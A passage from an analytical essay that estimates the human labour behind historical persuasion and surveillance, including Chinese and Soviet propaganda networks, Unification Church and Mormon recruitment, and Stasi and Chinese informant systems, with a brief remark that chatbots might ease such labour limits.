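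The party turned to volunteers because it had almost no professionals. Its central Propaganda Department had 131 posts for all of China in March 1950 and 200 at the end of the year. In early 1951 the department in Xinjiang consisted only of its head. Only 5 of the 35 counties in southern Sichuan had a head of propaganda. Zhu concludes that an uneven volunteer network was better than nothing and that the party had no other practical way to reach the whole country quickly. This is good evidence for the labor argument, since the party wanted to talk to everyone but lacked the trained people to do it.

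The gap between Heilongjiang and Shanghai also fits the argument. The Communists had been in power longer in the Northeast, where Heilongjiang is, than in Shanghai, which they took only in 1949. Among the regions Zhu compares, those with more party members per person mostly had more propagandists per person. Shanghai had millions of people able to do the talking, but only about 30,000 party members, including many officials who had come south with the army and generally did more senior work.

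The Central Committee had allowed only half a year to build the network, and some local officials met the deadline by just writing down names. One village in Kaitong county quickly produced 32 propagandists, ten of them primary school pupils. In a nearby village, a few members of the branch committee sat on a heated brick bed and listed 38 names. A village in Suihua had 34 propagandists, including two loafers and two good talkers whom everyone disliked.

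As a result, the totals are a poor measure of how much agitation took place. A report on Heilongjiang from April 1951 found that 17 percent of the propagandists were regularly active. Another 67 percent worked on and off, usually stopping when a campaign ended, and 16 percent did not meet the party's standards. *The Strategy and Tactics of Chinese Communist Propaganda as of 1952* (Frederick Yu, 1955), a study for the US Air Force, gives somewhat different figures for the same province. It cites the regional propaganda chief, who rated 23 percent as effective, 48 percent as sometimes effective and the rest as useless. If between 17 and 23 percent of China's 3.93 million propagandists were reliable, the country had one working propagandist for every 630 to 860 people. The true ratio may have been worse, because Heilongjiang had one of the best networks in the country.

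Propagandists also needed material and guidance. The CIA's *Weaknesses in Propaganda Network and Materials According to Two Chinese Writers* (1951) translates complaints from a Beijing magazine that they received too little of both. They did not know enough to help people who came to them with problems, and some made up their own methods without much regard for party policy. The party also caused part of the shortage of propagandists itself. The writers objected that certain places turned away farmers and workers who could not read well, although some of them were very good speakers.

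In August 1953 the Central Committee abolished the network in offices and schools, and in March 1958 it let each province decide whether to keep what was left. Party membership had by then doubled in six years, to 10.7 million in mid-1956, and the central Propaganda Department had 437 posts. Lu Dingyi, who headed the department, complained in 1956 that the propagandists spent so much time reporting to their superiors that they had none left for talking to workers. He thought the party, the youth league and the trade unions could do the job without a separate organization. The party clearly did not close the network for lack of volunteers. Hirano believes that personal propaganda stayed important at the local level after the network ended.

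### Did people listen?

Inkeles cites Soviet press reports that agitators struggled to attract even half of the people who were supposed to attend. Thousands of agitators gave up every year, under pressure from superiors to demand still more effort from tired audiences. A few thousand out of two million is a small loss, and the party could presumably replace them. The low attendance is harder to explain by a shortage of labor, because the agitators were present at those meetings.

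People who did attend learned something. Remington reports that Soviet sociologists tested workers at several enterprises in Moscow and Tomsk on party doctrine before and after a year of political education. Fewer than half could answer the questions at the start. By the following spring, 70 percent could pick out the correct answers, but only 27 percent could supply a correct answer themselves. The survey apparently had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from newspapers or from taking the same test twice. The test also didn't measure whether workers believed the doctrine.

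Chinese schools did no better, although they had pupils in class all day. In the winter of 1951, 48,065 middle school students in Beijing took a current affairs exam, and 27 percent passed. Fewer than 8 percent knew the name of a model worker who appeared in the Communist newspapers almost every day. Yu takes this as proof that the indoctrination program had failed. The results show that the students weren't paying attention to the news, but not what they thought of the party.

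Some Soviet evidence suggests that personal contact influenced people more than mass media did. In Gorky in 1980, workers and managers rated four sources of ideological influence inside their factories. They ranked organized discussions and political information sessions first, informal talk second, lectures third, and the factory's radio and newspapers last. Many people also needed help understanding the language of official sources. One Soviet researcher gave ordinary newspaper articles to 300 people and concluded that only 12 percent fully understood them. Remington finds that figure hard to believe, but thinks a third or more of the population probably could not follow official sources without help.

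In a survey at two scientific institutes in Moscow, about 45 percent of the scientists complained that political information sessions told them little that was new. Yet 44 percent named the answers to their own questions at these sessions as a prime source of information. This suggests that even skeptical listeners found it useful to hear a speaker who could answer unexpected questions, but not a volunteer reading from a prepared text.

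The people most exposed to official propaganda were also the most convinced. In Samarkand, 95 percent of people with permanent public assignments called themselves atheists, while most of those without such assignments said they were religious believers. Remington doubts that exposure explains this. He thinks people first decided to become activists, and that this decision made them more receptive to what they then heard. Everyone else tended to form their opinions with their coworkers, and a work group could cancel out the agitator's influence on its members.

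Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, the number of propagandists roughly doubled, and enrollment in political education grew from 8.5 million in 1965–66 to 23 million in 1981. The party also recruited people with more standing. By 1981, three quarters of agitators were engineers, technicians, agricultural specialists, foremen or prize-winning workers. Yet Sinitsyn, who worked in the party's archives, finds that propaganda became less and less effective, which suggests that a lack of labor was not the main problem. Many study circles existed only on paper, one student said of a typical class that "nobody listens to the talk," and organizers had to make attendance compulsory.

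Much else changed in those years, so this isn't a clean test. Soviet citizens became better educated, more of them traveled, and by 1976 hostile countries were broadcasting to them for a combined 253 hours a day. Shops were short of consumer goods. More and better agitation might have slowed the decline, but it did not stop it. Remington blames the incentives in particular. The party expected officials and activists to take part, but did not punish those who made only a token effort. Two million people working like that supply far fewer hours of real persuasion than one would expect from their number.

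### Radio, loudspeakers and schoolbooks

Broadcasting needs far fewer people per listener than agitation does. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had fewer than 75 radio receivers per thousand people. More than 80 percent of these were wired speakers, which received only what their local exchange sent down the line. The country had more than 10,000 exchanges, and Inkeles's figures work out to about 1,200 speakers per exchange. A whole family could listen to each speaker, while an agitator had to cover about a hundred people.

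The wires also let the party keep out other opinions with hardly any labor. Nobody could tune a wired speaker to a foreign station, so the Voice of America could not reach at least 80 percent of its potential audience even before the Soviet government jammed it. An agitator, by contrast, had to compete with whatever else his listeners had heard.

China also used loudspeakers. David Shambaugh notes in *China's Propaganda System* (2007) that they eventually reached every neighborhood and village under Mao. An early 1950s account in the document collection *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China* describes radio networks in North China with one operator and one receiver in each district and county.

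The *Notice of the Central Committee on Focusing on the Use of Radio*, from April 1951, praises Tianjin for having organized 500,000 people a few days earlier to hear a broadcast about the campaign against counterrevolutionaries. Within three hours the station received more than 600 letters and 4,000 telephone calls, which the notice describes as enthusiastic. They came from fewer than one listener in a hundred, and opponents of the campaign had good reason not to call. Radio saved the party many speakers that day, but the party still needed organizers to bring half a million people to the loudspeakers.

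Better evidence on whether radio changes minds comes from Germany. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared districts with stronger and weaker radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled the stations, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people had better access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took control of the stations, the effect reversed, and radio later helped the party recruit members. The effect also depended on what listeners already thought. Anti-Semitic broadcasts had the most effect in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and they backfired where there had been little of it. A broadcaster says the same thing to everyone and, unlike a good agitator, can't see when the message is annoying the audience.

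The best-known study of schoolbooks is *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues. China introduced new high school textbooks between 2004 and 2010, in different provinces in different years. The researchers surveyed about two thousand students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those from the same province who had started high school just before the books arrived. Students who had used the new books had more favorable views of China's government and were more skeptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed.

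Both studies compare otherwise similar people, which the Soviet surveys could not do. They are good evidence that a government could shift opinions across a whole country without assigning someone to persuade each person. In the Chinese case, the government changed the text and left the rest to teachers it already paid. For changes of this size, labor was not much of a limit even before AI.

But the students who used the textbooks also had personal contact, because they had spent years in class with a teacher, and they had to know the material for their examinations. They did not have to give up a faith or denounce their fathers, as Mr. Hu's classmates did at the revolutionary university. Their views shifted somewhat in a direction that the rest of their schooling already favored. Neither study tested whether a book or a broadcast could convert people who strongly disagreed, and the labor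 argument says such people need personal attention.

Soviet leaders did not treat broadcasting as a replacement for agitators. The number of television sets rose from 25.5 million in 1967 to 75 million in 1981, and over roughly the same period the party doubled its number of propagandists. The party may have thought television could not do their job, or it may just have kept adding to a system that nobody wanted to be responsible for cutting.

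## How much personal contact does cult recruitment take?

Religious movements in free countries can't imprison people or force them to attend meetings, so their recruiters have to make people want to come back, usually by befriending them. Much of the evidence on how much work this takes comes from Mormon missionaries and the Unification Church. The press called the Unification Church a cult and its members Moonies, after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. Sociologists mostly prefer the term "new religious movement" because "cult" has become a term of abuse and the groups it covers differ widely.

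### Converts in the neighborhood

In 1959 a former professor from Seoul brought Moon's teachings to a university town in the Pacific Northwest. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, the sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) give her the pseudonym Miss Lee. She gained five fully committed converts in two years. The group then moved to a large West Coast city, where it gained 15 more by mid-1963. By the end of 1964 it had more than 150 adherents.

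The sociologist Sean Everton (2013) writes in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* that Miss Lee's early talks at public events produced no converts. Her first American converts already knew one another. Bertha, a housewife who was new to the area, was the first to meet Miss Lee. Bertha was friends with two neighbors, Minnie Mae and Alice. Alice's husband and a friend of his from the plywood factory also joined. All five said they believed many months before they did much about it. They committed themselves only after Miss Lee moved into Alice's house, a few dozen yards from the other two women.

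Lofland and Stark observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and concluded that full conversion required seven things. The person had to:

1. feel strong and lasting frustration;
2. tend to see problems in religious terms;
3. be searching for a new faith, having found the churches inadequate;
4. meet the group at a turning point, such as a move or a failure at college;
5. form a close bond with at least one member;
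6. have no close friends or relatives outside who were able to hold them back;
7. spend time with committed members every day.

The group could do little about the first four conditions except look for people who already met them. Friendship and daily contact took members' time. Most people who said they believed became full-time workers after a few weeks or, more often, a few months of this contact. One woman moved into the group's communal house only after 11 months of pressure, but was totally dedicated two months later.

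Friends and family outside the group could quickly undo recruiters' work. A newly married student had begun to accept the doctrine, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he announced in tears that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true.

Lofland and Stark write that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". They cite Schein's finding that cellmates had much the same influence in Chinese prisons. But cellmates were with a prisoner all day, while a wife or an old friend could draw a potential convert away from a recruiter.

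The sociologists had full information on only 15 converts, all from one group. According to Breschel, Lofland later said he had not meant the model for wider use. Some groups also seem to have relied less on friendship to recruit. Balch and Taylor (1977) describe a group that followed two UFO prophets called Bo and Peep. Its members met outsiders mainly at public meetings, where they discussed only the message, often in stock answers that made them sound like tape recordings. Lewis (2014), in *Sects & Stats*, finds that friends and relatives are not always the main way converts first encounter a new religion, and that the pattern changes as a movement develops.

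### Cold calls and friends' homes

Mormon records allow a comparison between strangers and friends. For *Networks of Faith* (1980), Stark and William Bainbridge obtained data on the work of all Mormon missionaries in Washington State in 1976–77. Everton summarizes the results:

| How the missionaries met the person | Share who joined |
|---|---|
| Going door to door | 0.1% |
| A Mormon gave them the name, but they did not say who | 7% |
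| A Mormon gave them the name, and they said who | 8% |
| In the home of a Mormon friend or relative | about 50% |

These figures exaggerate what the friend's presence achieved. People who agree to meet missionaries in a friend's living room are usually curious already, since those who aren't can decline. The friend may also have spent months preparing for that evening. An article in the church's official magazine told members to build close ties with non-Mormons first and to avoid or play down religion while doing so. Stark and Bainbridge conclude that ordinary members do most of the recruiting, so the missionaries' hours are only part of the labor.

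Strangers still helped the early Mormon church grow by introducing people to it, even if friends did most of the persuading afterwards. Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022) looks at 166 early Mormons in Kirtland, Ohio, for whom enough information survives. About 47 percent had heard of the church through missionaries or printed materials, though some of them may have already known members.

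The church's own figures give a rough price for a convert. An interview in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Status Report on Missionary Work* (1977) puts the average at 4.40 converts per full-time missionary in 1974 and 5.95 in 1976. If a missionary works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, that gives for 1976:

3,000 hours ÷ 5.95 converts ≈ 500 hours per convert

The 1974 average gives about 680 hours. Both figures leave out the time members spent on their friends and count every baptism, whether or not the convert stayed.

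LDS missionaries spend most of their hours on people who never join. *What We Can Learn From the Persuasion of LDS Missionaries* (The Perfect Response) quotes a former missionary who thought he had talked to nearly 10,000 people during 22 months in Ohio and Greece.

### A weekend with the Moonies

The British sociologist Eileen Barker wanted to know why well-educated young people joined the Unification Church. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she explains that she insisted on independent funding and a complete membership list so that she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time.

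In 1979 she tracked more than a thousand people who had signed up for the church's residential workshops in and around London. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. A 1984 Spectator review of her book reports that only 4 percent of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop were full-time members two years later.

In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter found similar rates in the United States. He gave psychological tests to people attending a 21-day series of workshops. Seventy-one percent dropped out after the first two days, and 9 percent joined the church. Those who joined felt no closer to the group and believed its teachings no more than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker ties to people outside. In *Research on Destructive Cults*, Langone warns that studies that depend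 on a group's cooperation can have biased samples, and gives Galanter's work on the church as an example. Barker's study also needed the church's cooperation, but she had the full membership list.

Members worked on their guests as a team. According to The Spectator, they never left guests alone and complimented them constantly. In Liverpool, someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. At the church's center in Barrytown, New York, a "buddy system" paired guests with members, and one group of guests had to insist on limited periods of free conversation. On a farm in California, members filled the day with meetings, volleyball and group hikes. According to The New York Review of Books, a recruit named Chris became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group and was soon selling flowers on the streets of Berkeley.

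### Hours for each lasting recruit

Nobody recorded the members' hours, but they can be estimated from the published rates. At the London rate, 1,000 guests would yield 40 full-time members after two years. The estimate assumes that guests continued to later workshops at Galanter's rate of 29 percent, and that those who continued stayed for half of the remaining 19 days on average. It also relies on guesses that each guest had one member's full attention for 16 hours a day and that finding each guest took ten hours of street work and conversation.

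| Work | Calculation | Member-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding guests | 1,000 × 10 hours | 10,000 |
| First two days | 1,000 × 2 days × 16 hours | 32,000 |
| Later workshops | 290 × 9.5 days × 16 hours | 44,080 |
| Total | | 86,080 |

86,080 hours ÷ 40 recruits ≈ 2,150 hours per recruit still present after two years

If one member can look after three guests at once, the estimate falls to about 880 hours. Every ten extra hours spent finding each guest would add 250 hours to the estimate. It excludes the time members spent with recruits after they joined.

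Chinese officials may have spent a similar number of hours on Dr. Vincent, who began to change back within days of his release. The Unification Church got better results for the hours it spent, but mainly because it could give up on the 96 percent who didn't want to stay, which a prison that has to reform everyone it holds can't do.

The recruits' work also made up for the labor spent on recruiting them. A full-time member who worked 60 hours a week for 50 weeks would supply 3,000 unpaid hours a year, and would match even the higher estimate in less than nine months. Members had to spend some of those hours raising money, but the church could use the rest for recruiting. Such a group can keep expanding its workforce for as long as it can find people willing to join.

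### Was it brainwashing?

Many parents of converts believed the church had brainwashed their children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult sons and daughters and hold them until they gave up the faith. The belief in brainwashing spread after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, Guyana.

Barker thinks her figures show that recruitment was neither irresistible nor irreversible, because it failed with 90 percent of the people exposed to it and most of the rest left within two years. Her *Religious Movements* (1986) adds that supporters of the brainwashing account had seldom studied current members. They relied mainly on former members, especially deprogrammed ones, who condemned the movements much more strongly than people who had left on their own. Psychological tests also gave little support to the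 idea that converts were unusually weak.

Critics have replied that 4 percent is a remarkable result for a weekend. By their count, only about 1 percent of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when he called for converts, and those people then went home to their jobs and families. But people who agree to spend a weekend with a religious group are probably more open to joining than people in a stadium, so the members' efforts probably don't explain the whole difference.

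In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki looked for coercion in how hard it is for a member to leave. He quotes another sociologist, Stephen Kent, who regards brainwashing as a way of keeping members rather than recruiting them. On this view, someone can join freely and later find it very hard to leave. The members Lofland and Stark studied typically lived together and pooled their wages, and two of the women had left their husbands and children. A member who leaves such a group can lose their home and nearly all their friends at once.

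Barker's figures show that most recruits could leave, because most did. But those who left early had less to lose, and the figures don't measure how free the others felt after five or ten years. Zablocki's claim is most plausible for these long-term members, and a study of workshop guests provides little evidence about them.

Groups also need less labor to keep members when leaving is hard. A member who has no savings and no friends outside may stay without being persuaded. In a study of a doomsday group, Stark and Bainbridge found that two-thirds of the members with no relatives in the group left, compared with 14 percent of the leaders' direct relatives, as Everton reports in *Networks and Religion*. The leaders' relatives may have believed more strongly to begin with, but leaving the faith also meant giving up their families.

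### Keeping members

When people can easily leave, someone has to keep reinforcing their new belief. Schein and colleagues cite an informal survey of people who converted at Billy Graham's rallies, which found that only those whom local churches took in kept their faith. Schein would call the others' loss of faith a failure of refreezing, since they went home to people who did not support the new belief. An informal survey is weak evidence, and the most committed converts were probably also the most likely to join a church. Still, the result fits what happened to Westerners after they left Chinese prisons.

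Graham's 1976 campaign in Seattle shows how much follow-up work one preacher can create. His organization recorded 18,136 "inquirers", according to Christianity Today's *How Effective Are City-Wide Crusades?* The area had about 1,200 churches, so each would have had about 15 new people to look after. If a church member spent two hours a week with each inquirer for a year, the total would be almost 1.9 million hours. Graham could speak to a whole stadium at once, but this follow-up would have required many other people.

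Lofland and Stark report that when a convert to the Unification Church began to waver, other members were there to help them through what the group called an "attack of Satan". As in Vincent's cell, people who lived together could do this with little extra effort. Even so, most of the recruits Barker studied left within two years.

Recruiting may also strengthen the recruiter's own belief. The Perfect Response suggests that Mormon missions can have a crucial effect on the missionaries, who persuade themselves while trying to persuade others. A church that handed this work to someone else might gain more converts but end up with less committed members.

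### Too few recruiters, or too few willing people?

The labor argument implies that these groups stayed small because they had too few recruiters. But most people may not want to join, in which case more recruiters would bring in few extra members.

Cumorah, a website about Mormon missionary work, blames a lack of contact. In a 1999 survey in two Eastern European capitals, only 2 to 4 percent of people said that a Mormon missionary had ever approached them, while over 70 percent said a Jehovah's Witness had. On this evidence, the Mormons must have missed some people there who would have joined. But reaching that many people takes a lot of labor. Laurence Iannaccone and Stark estimate that even a dedicated Jehovah's Witness has about a 95 percent chance of converting nobody in a given year.

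A better test came when the Mormon church lowered the minimum age for missionaries in October 2012. It had 58,500 missionaries that month, and a little over a year later it had almost 82,000, PBS reported. By 2014 the number of missionaries had risen by 44 percent, but the number of converts had risen by only 9 percent, to almost 300,000 a year. These figures give:

before: 275,000 converts ÷ 58,500 missionaries ≈ 4.7 each

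after: 300,000 converts ÷ 84,000 missionaries ≈ 3.6 each

added: 25,000 converts ÷ 25,500 missionaries ≈ 1 each

Each additional missionary therefore brought in about one convert a year, roughly a fifth of the earlier average. The new missionaries were younger, which may explain some of the drop, and other things could have changed in those two years. But a drop is also what one would expect if introductions from friends were scarce, because the church had added thousands of people to teach those who were interested, while its members had about as many friends as before.

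The church could probably have handled more guests at its London workshops too, if more people had wanted to come. Twenty-nine full-time members, each working 3,000 hours a year, could have done all the work in the higher estimate. Barker put the church's membership in Britain at fewer than 150, so workshops for a thousand guests would have occupied about a fifth of its members. Most of Galanter's subjects left after two days of close attention, and it seems unlikely that a few more members in the room would have changed their minds.

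More recruiters would help most in recruiting lonely people. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark points out that groups which befriend isolated people grow very slowly, because such converts have few friends to bring in after them. Members have to start again with a stranger each time, and many lack the social skills to do so. Religions that grow quickly get most of their converts through the friends and families of earlier converts. The labor of making friends does limit the growth of groups that depend on isolated people. A chatbot that people accepted as a friend might relax that limit, though the converts would still have few others to bring in.

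## How many officers and informants did police states need?

Unlike agitators and religious recruiters, who worked mainly to persuade people, secret police worked mainly to watch them. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had one of the largest staffs of any secret police for the size of its country. In 1989, when the Communist government collapsed, it employed 91,015 people full time, or about 0.6 percent of a population of 16 million. The historian Gary Bruce writes in Spiekermann's *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014) that it also had 173,000 informants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a later count of 189,000.

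Before the war the Gestapo had about 7,000 employees, far fewer than the Stasi, for a population more than three times East Germany's. Many Germans denounced others without being asked, which spared the Gestapo much of the work of recruiting informants. So the number of officers a police state needs depends partly on how many people volunteer information.

### The work of one district office

Perleberg was an outlying district of about 90,000 people. Its Stasi office had 53 full-time employees in 1989, but only 24 of them watched the population (Bruce also gives 18). Most of the others were clerks or guards. The office had about 624 informants in 1988.

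Officers spent much of their time meeting these informants. In 1987 they held 2,787 meetings, and the informants wrote more than 5,000 reports.

2,787 meetings ÷ 24 officers ≈ 116 meetings per officer

5,000 reports ÷ 24 officers ≈ 208 reports per officer

If a meeting took four hours, including preparation and travel, and a report took an hour to read and file, each officer spent about 670 hours a year on informants, not counting recruitment. That is nearly half of a 1,500-hour working year.

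Recruiting was slow because officers were supposed to research a candidate thoroughly before approaching them. The Stasi's leaders had learned that people who informed under pressure were of little use, and their guidelines discouraged coercion. But officers usually still looked for something compromising in the candidate's past. One teacher asked to stop informing because his Christian faith prevented him from spying on people. His officer asked whether he liked his teaching job, and the teacher agreed to continue.

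The Stasi promoted officers partly for how many informants they recruited and how often they met them, so many officers chose the people who were easiest to recruit. About half of all informants belonged to the ruling party, compared with one adult in five. Neighbors usually knew who the party members were and were presumably careful around them. Nearly a fifth of informants only lent the Stasi a room for its meetings, and another fifth reported only in general terms. That leaves about 110,000 who spied on people in the usual sense.

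Officers also got tips from school principals, factory managers and landlords whom they had never formally recruited. In Perleberg's last years, at least 40 percent of operations began with such tips or with mail inspections. Receiving a tip took the Stasi almost no work, but checking it could take a lot. In the 1950s, a 70-year-old man reported that his cleaning lady was a Western spy. The Stasi investigated for a year before it found that she had refused to sleep with him.

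### Mail, telephones and harassment

The Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's *Schaubild Postkontrolle* shows how the Stasi inspected mail. The post office had to hand over all items before delivering them. Stasi staff opened letters, copied some, compared handwriting to identify the writers, resealed most of the envelopes and returned them to the post office.

Telephone tapping took still more time because somebody had to listen. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, mention two million tapped conversations. If each one took an hour to listen to and type up, the work would have occupied more than 1,300 people for a year.

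Covert harassment probably took the most time per target. The Stasi secretly broke into critics' apartments, intimidated them and "disrupted" opposition groups, according to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files. It also spread stories about people with enough truth to be believable. To do this well, officers had to know a person's friends, job and weaknesses, so they could do it only to carefully chosen targets.

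### Whom the Stasi watched

Each of Perleberg's 24 officers covered about 3,750 residents, so they could give most people very little attention. The historian Jens Gieseke writes in Spiekermann's volume that local offices concentrated on a few problems. Stopping people from leaving the country was the most demanding. From 1961 on, 70 to 80 percent of arrests were of people who had tried to leave. The Stasi also monitored the economy and looked for Western influence, especially among officials, managers, and army and police officers.

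Workers could complain about wages and prices, and even tell political jokes, with little risk. The Stasi called such remarks "politically unclear" rather than "hostile". It did not tolerate strikes, and these almost disappeared. It was lenient about complaints partly because it did not have the staff to investigate everyone who grumbled, and partly because the government wanted workers to accept its rule.

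Even a dense network of informants could fail. In the village of Dabel, where a historian later identified 46 informants, somebody painted hostile graffiti in the 1960s, once on the wall of the local policeman's house. The officers were convinced that the villagers knew who had done it, but for years they could not find out.

### Why China has fewer secret police

In his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes how China staffs its police state differently from East Germany. He estimates in an interview with Kuo, *‘The Sentinel State’*, that China's domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, it would have 8.4 million. China has only about 2 million uniformed police of all kinds.

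| | East Germany, 1989 | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16 million | 1.4 billion |
| Secret police | 91,000 | 100,000 |
| People per member of the secret police | 176 | 14,000 |
| Informants | 173,000–189,000 | 9.8–15.4 million |
| Informants as a share of the population | 1.1–1.2% | 0.7–1.1% |
| Informants per member of the secret police | 2 | 98–154 |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The Stasi's total includes clerks, guards and foreign intelligence staff, while the Chinese figure leaves out the separate Ministry of State Security. But even if only 45 percent of all Stasi employees did surveillance, as in Perleberg, China would need 3.8 million agents to match the Stasi's ratio of agents to population.

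China has almost as many informants per person as East Germany had, but it needs fewer secret police because universities, state-owned companies, neighborhood committees and local party branches recruit and supervise most of the informants. Party committees coordinate this work, and companies and universities pay much of the cost. Pei calls the system "distributed surveillance". He explains in WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) that the arrangement also reduces a political risk, since a secret police that controls all the agents and information can turn on the party.

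So China needs a lot of labor for surveillance, but many of the people who do it are unpaid or on other payrolls. Under "grid management", local governments divide neighborhoods into areas of about 1,000 people, each with a paid attendant who patrols it and reports problems through a smartphone app. Covering the whole population this way would take 1.4 million attendants, 14 times the number of domestic security agents. Deng, Demes and Chen report in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* that 93 percent of communities had adopted the system by the end of 2016. Attendants also recruit volunteers, including hundreds of couriers in one Beijing district.

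Spreading the work among so many people makes it harder to check. Deng and colleagues write that local officials may exaggerate or invent small problems, such as poor restaurant hygiene, to get credit for solving them. They may also hide serious protests to avoid punishment, much as Soviet agitators hid discontent in their own groups.

### What do China's informants report?

China publishes no national count of informants, but local governments include some figures in yearbooks that list their accomplishments. From these, Pei estimated that 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population are *xinxiyuan*, the most common type of informant. Local party organizations seem to recruit them. The estimate excludes the more specialized informants who work for the police.

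The method is risky because places that publish their figures may differ from those that don't, and because local officials have reasons to inflate their numbers, as some did with their lists of propagandists in the early 1950s.

The yearbooks also suggest that many informants do nothing, since each supplies an average of only 0.4 pieces of information. Pei concludes that roughly 60 percent are inactive. That is the minimum, because the share is higher if any informant supplies more than one piece. Pei thinks people agree to inform because refusing is risky, and then avoid spying on their neighbors and colleagues. A taxi driver, for example, has to renew his license every year, so he can hardly refuse the police.

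East Germans who refused to inform usually suffered no consequences, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*, but Bruce points out that they did not know this at the time.

Very few of the reports concern opponents of the government. In an interview with Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, Pei says that only about 3 percent contain what officials call "enemy intelligence", on dissidents or banned religious groups, for example. The rest cover such things as reactions to government policy, unemployment and house prices. Applied to Pei's estimates, these shares give:

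9.8–15.4 million informants × 0.4 ≈ 3.9–6.2 million reports

3.9–6.2 million reports × 3% ≈ 120,000–180,000 on enemies

That is about one report on an enemy for every 83 informants. This ratio doesn't measure how many of those reports were true or useful.

Perleberg's informants each wrote about eight reports per year, 20 times the Chinese average if Pei's figure is also annual. The two figures are hard to compare because Stasi officers had an incentive to collect reports regardless of their value. Still, Perleberg had one officer for every 26 informants, and regular meetings probably made it harder for informants to do nothing. If so, China's system saves officers' time but gets less information from each informant.

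### Labor or technology?

In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), Pei argues that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on labor and organization rather than facial recognition or big data. The party built its network of informants soon after it took power in 1949. In the 1980s, some local police had no cameras to photograph crime scenes.

Pei also thinks technology is easier to evade than informants. A mask can defeat facial recognition, and a phone wrapped in aluminum foil can't be tracked, but nobody knows which colleague is an informant. Local officials and informants still do most of the checking on the whereabouts of people on the government's watch lists. Pei estimates that the two main lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people, or at most slightly under 1 percent of the population.

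Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one important target. Even if China used all 2 million of its uniformed police for this, they could cover only 400,000 people, or 3 to 6 percent of those on the lists. Pei thinks the whole system could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population began to protest.

His evidence for the importance of labor is good, but his evidence against technology is weaker. He says researchers know little about how the technical systems work, because the details are secret. One of his own examples also suggests that technology can replace some of the labor. In late 2022, people protested in several Chinese cities against the country's strict COVID-19 policy. Many wore masks and hoods but brought their phones. The police used location data to identify them, which would once have required informants, but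 officers still visited them in person.

### How informants create distrust

An informant can be useful to the government without reporting anything. If people know that some of their colleagues inform, but not which ones, they have to be careful with all of them. Pei thinks this distrust makes protests very difficult to organize. Inactive informants create as much distrust as active ones, provided nobody can tell them apart.

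Many East Germans felt the Stasi's presence like a "scratchy undershirt", as the dissident Jens Reich put it. They joked about the microphones in their telephones and guessed which of their colleagues were spies. Gieseke notes that a recruitment attempt reminded people of the Stasi's power even if they refused.

Informing can also tie the informant to the regime. Chinese students who inform may get party membership or a place in a good graduate program, and would then have something to lose if the party fell. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of a lecture by Pei, informers receive political indoctrination and may not communicate with one another. Schein's prisoners often came to justify having denounced a friend, and some informants may do the same. But the Stasi complained in 1953 that heavy-handed recruitment had produced informants who "spoke out of both sides of their mouth".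 Many people probably adapted outwardly without becoming more loyal.

### What spying did to East Germans

Lichter and colleagues measured how Stasi informants affected trust after East Germany ceased to exist. Simply comparing counties with many informants to counties with few could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informants to places that already differed in trust or wealth.

The economists therefore used an oddity of East German government. The central government made nearly all political decisions, but each of the Stasi's district offices could decide how to watch its own territory. Two neighboring counties could have similar populations and the same laws, yet different numbers of informants because a district border ran between them. The study compared such pairs:

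outcome = β × informant density + effect of the county pair + other characteristics + error

Here β is the effect of having more informants. To exclude local reasons for a high informant density, the researchers predicted each county's density from the average in the rest of its district and used that prediction in place of the actual density. Their data came from a survey that had followed East Germans since 1990, and they classified people by where they had lived in 1989.

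The average county had 38 active informants per 10,000 people. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, about 14 more informants per 10,000.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of about 14 more informants per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Cooperative behavior toward others | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
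| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

The survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the informants stopped reporting. Voter turnout was already lower in the more heavily watched counties in 1990, before people could read their Stasi files. This suggests that the spying itself did the damage, rather than later revelations about it. The effects were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

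These results depend heavily on the border comparison. In a simple comparison of all counties, people trusted strangers slightly more where there were more informants. The researchers have good reasons to distrust that correlation, and they found no differences between the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s that would explain their results. But the estimates would be wrong if places on opposite sides of the district borders also differed in some way the researchers did not measure.

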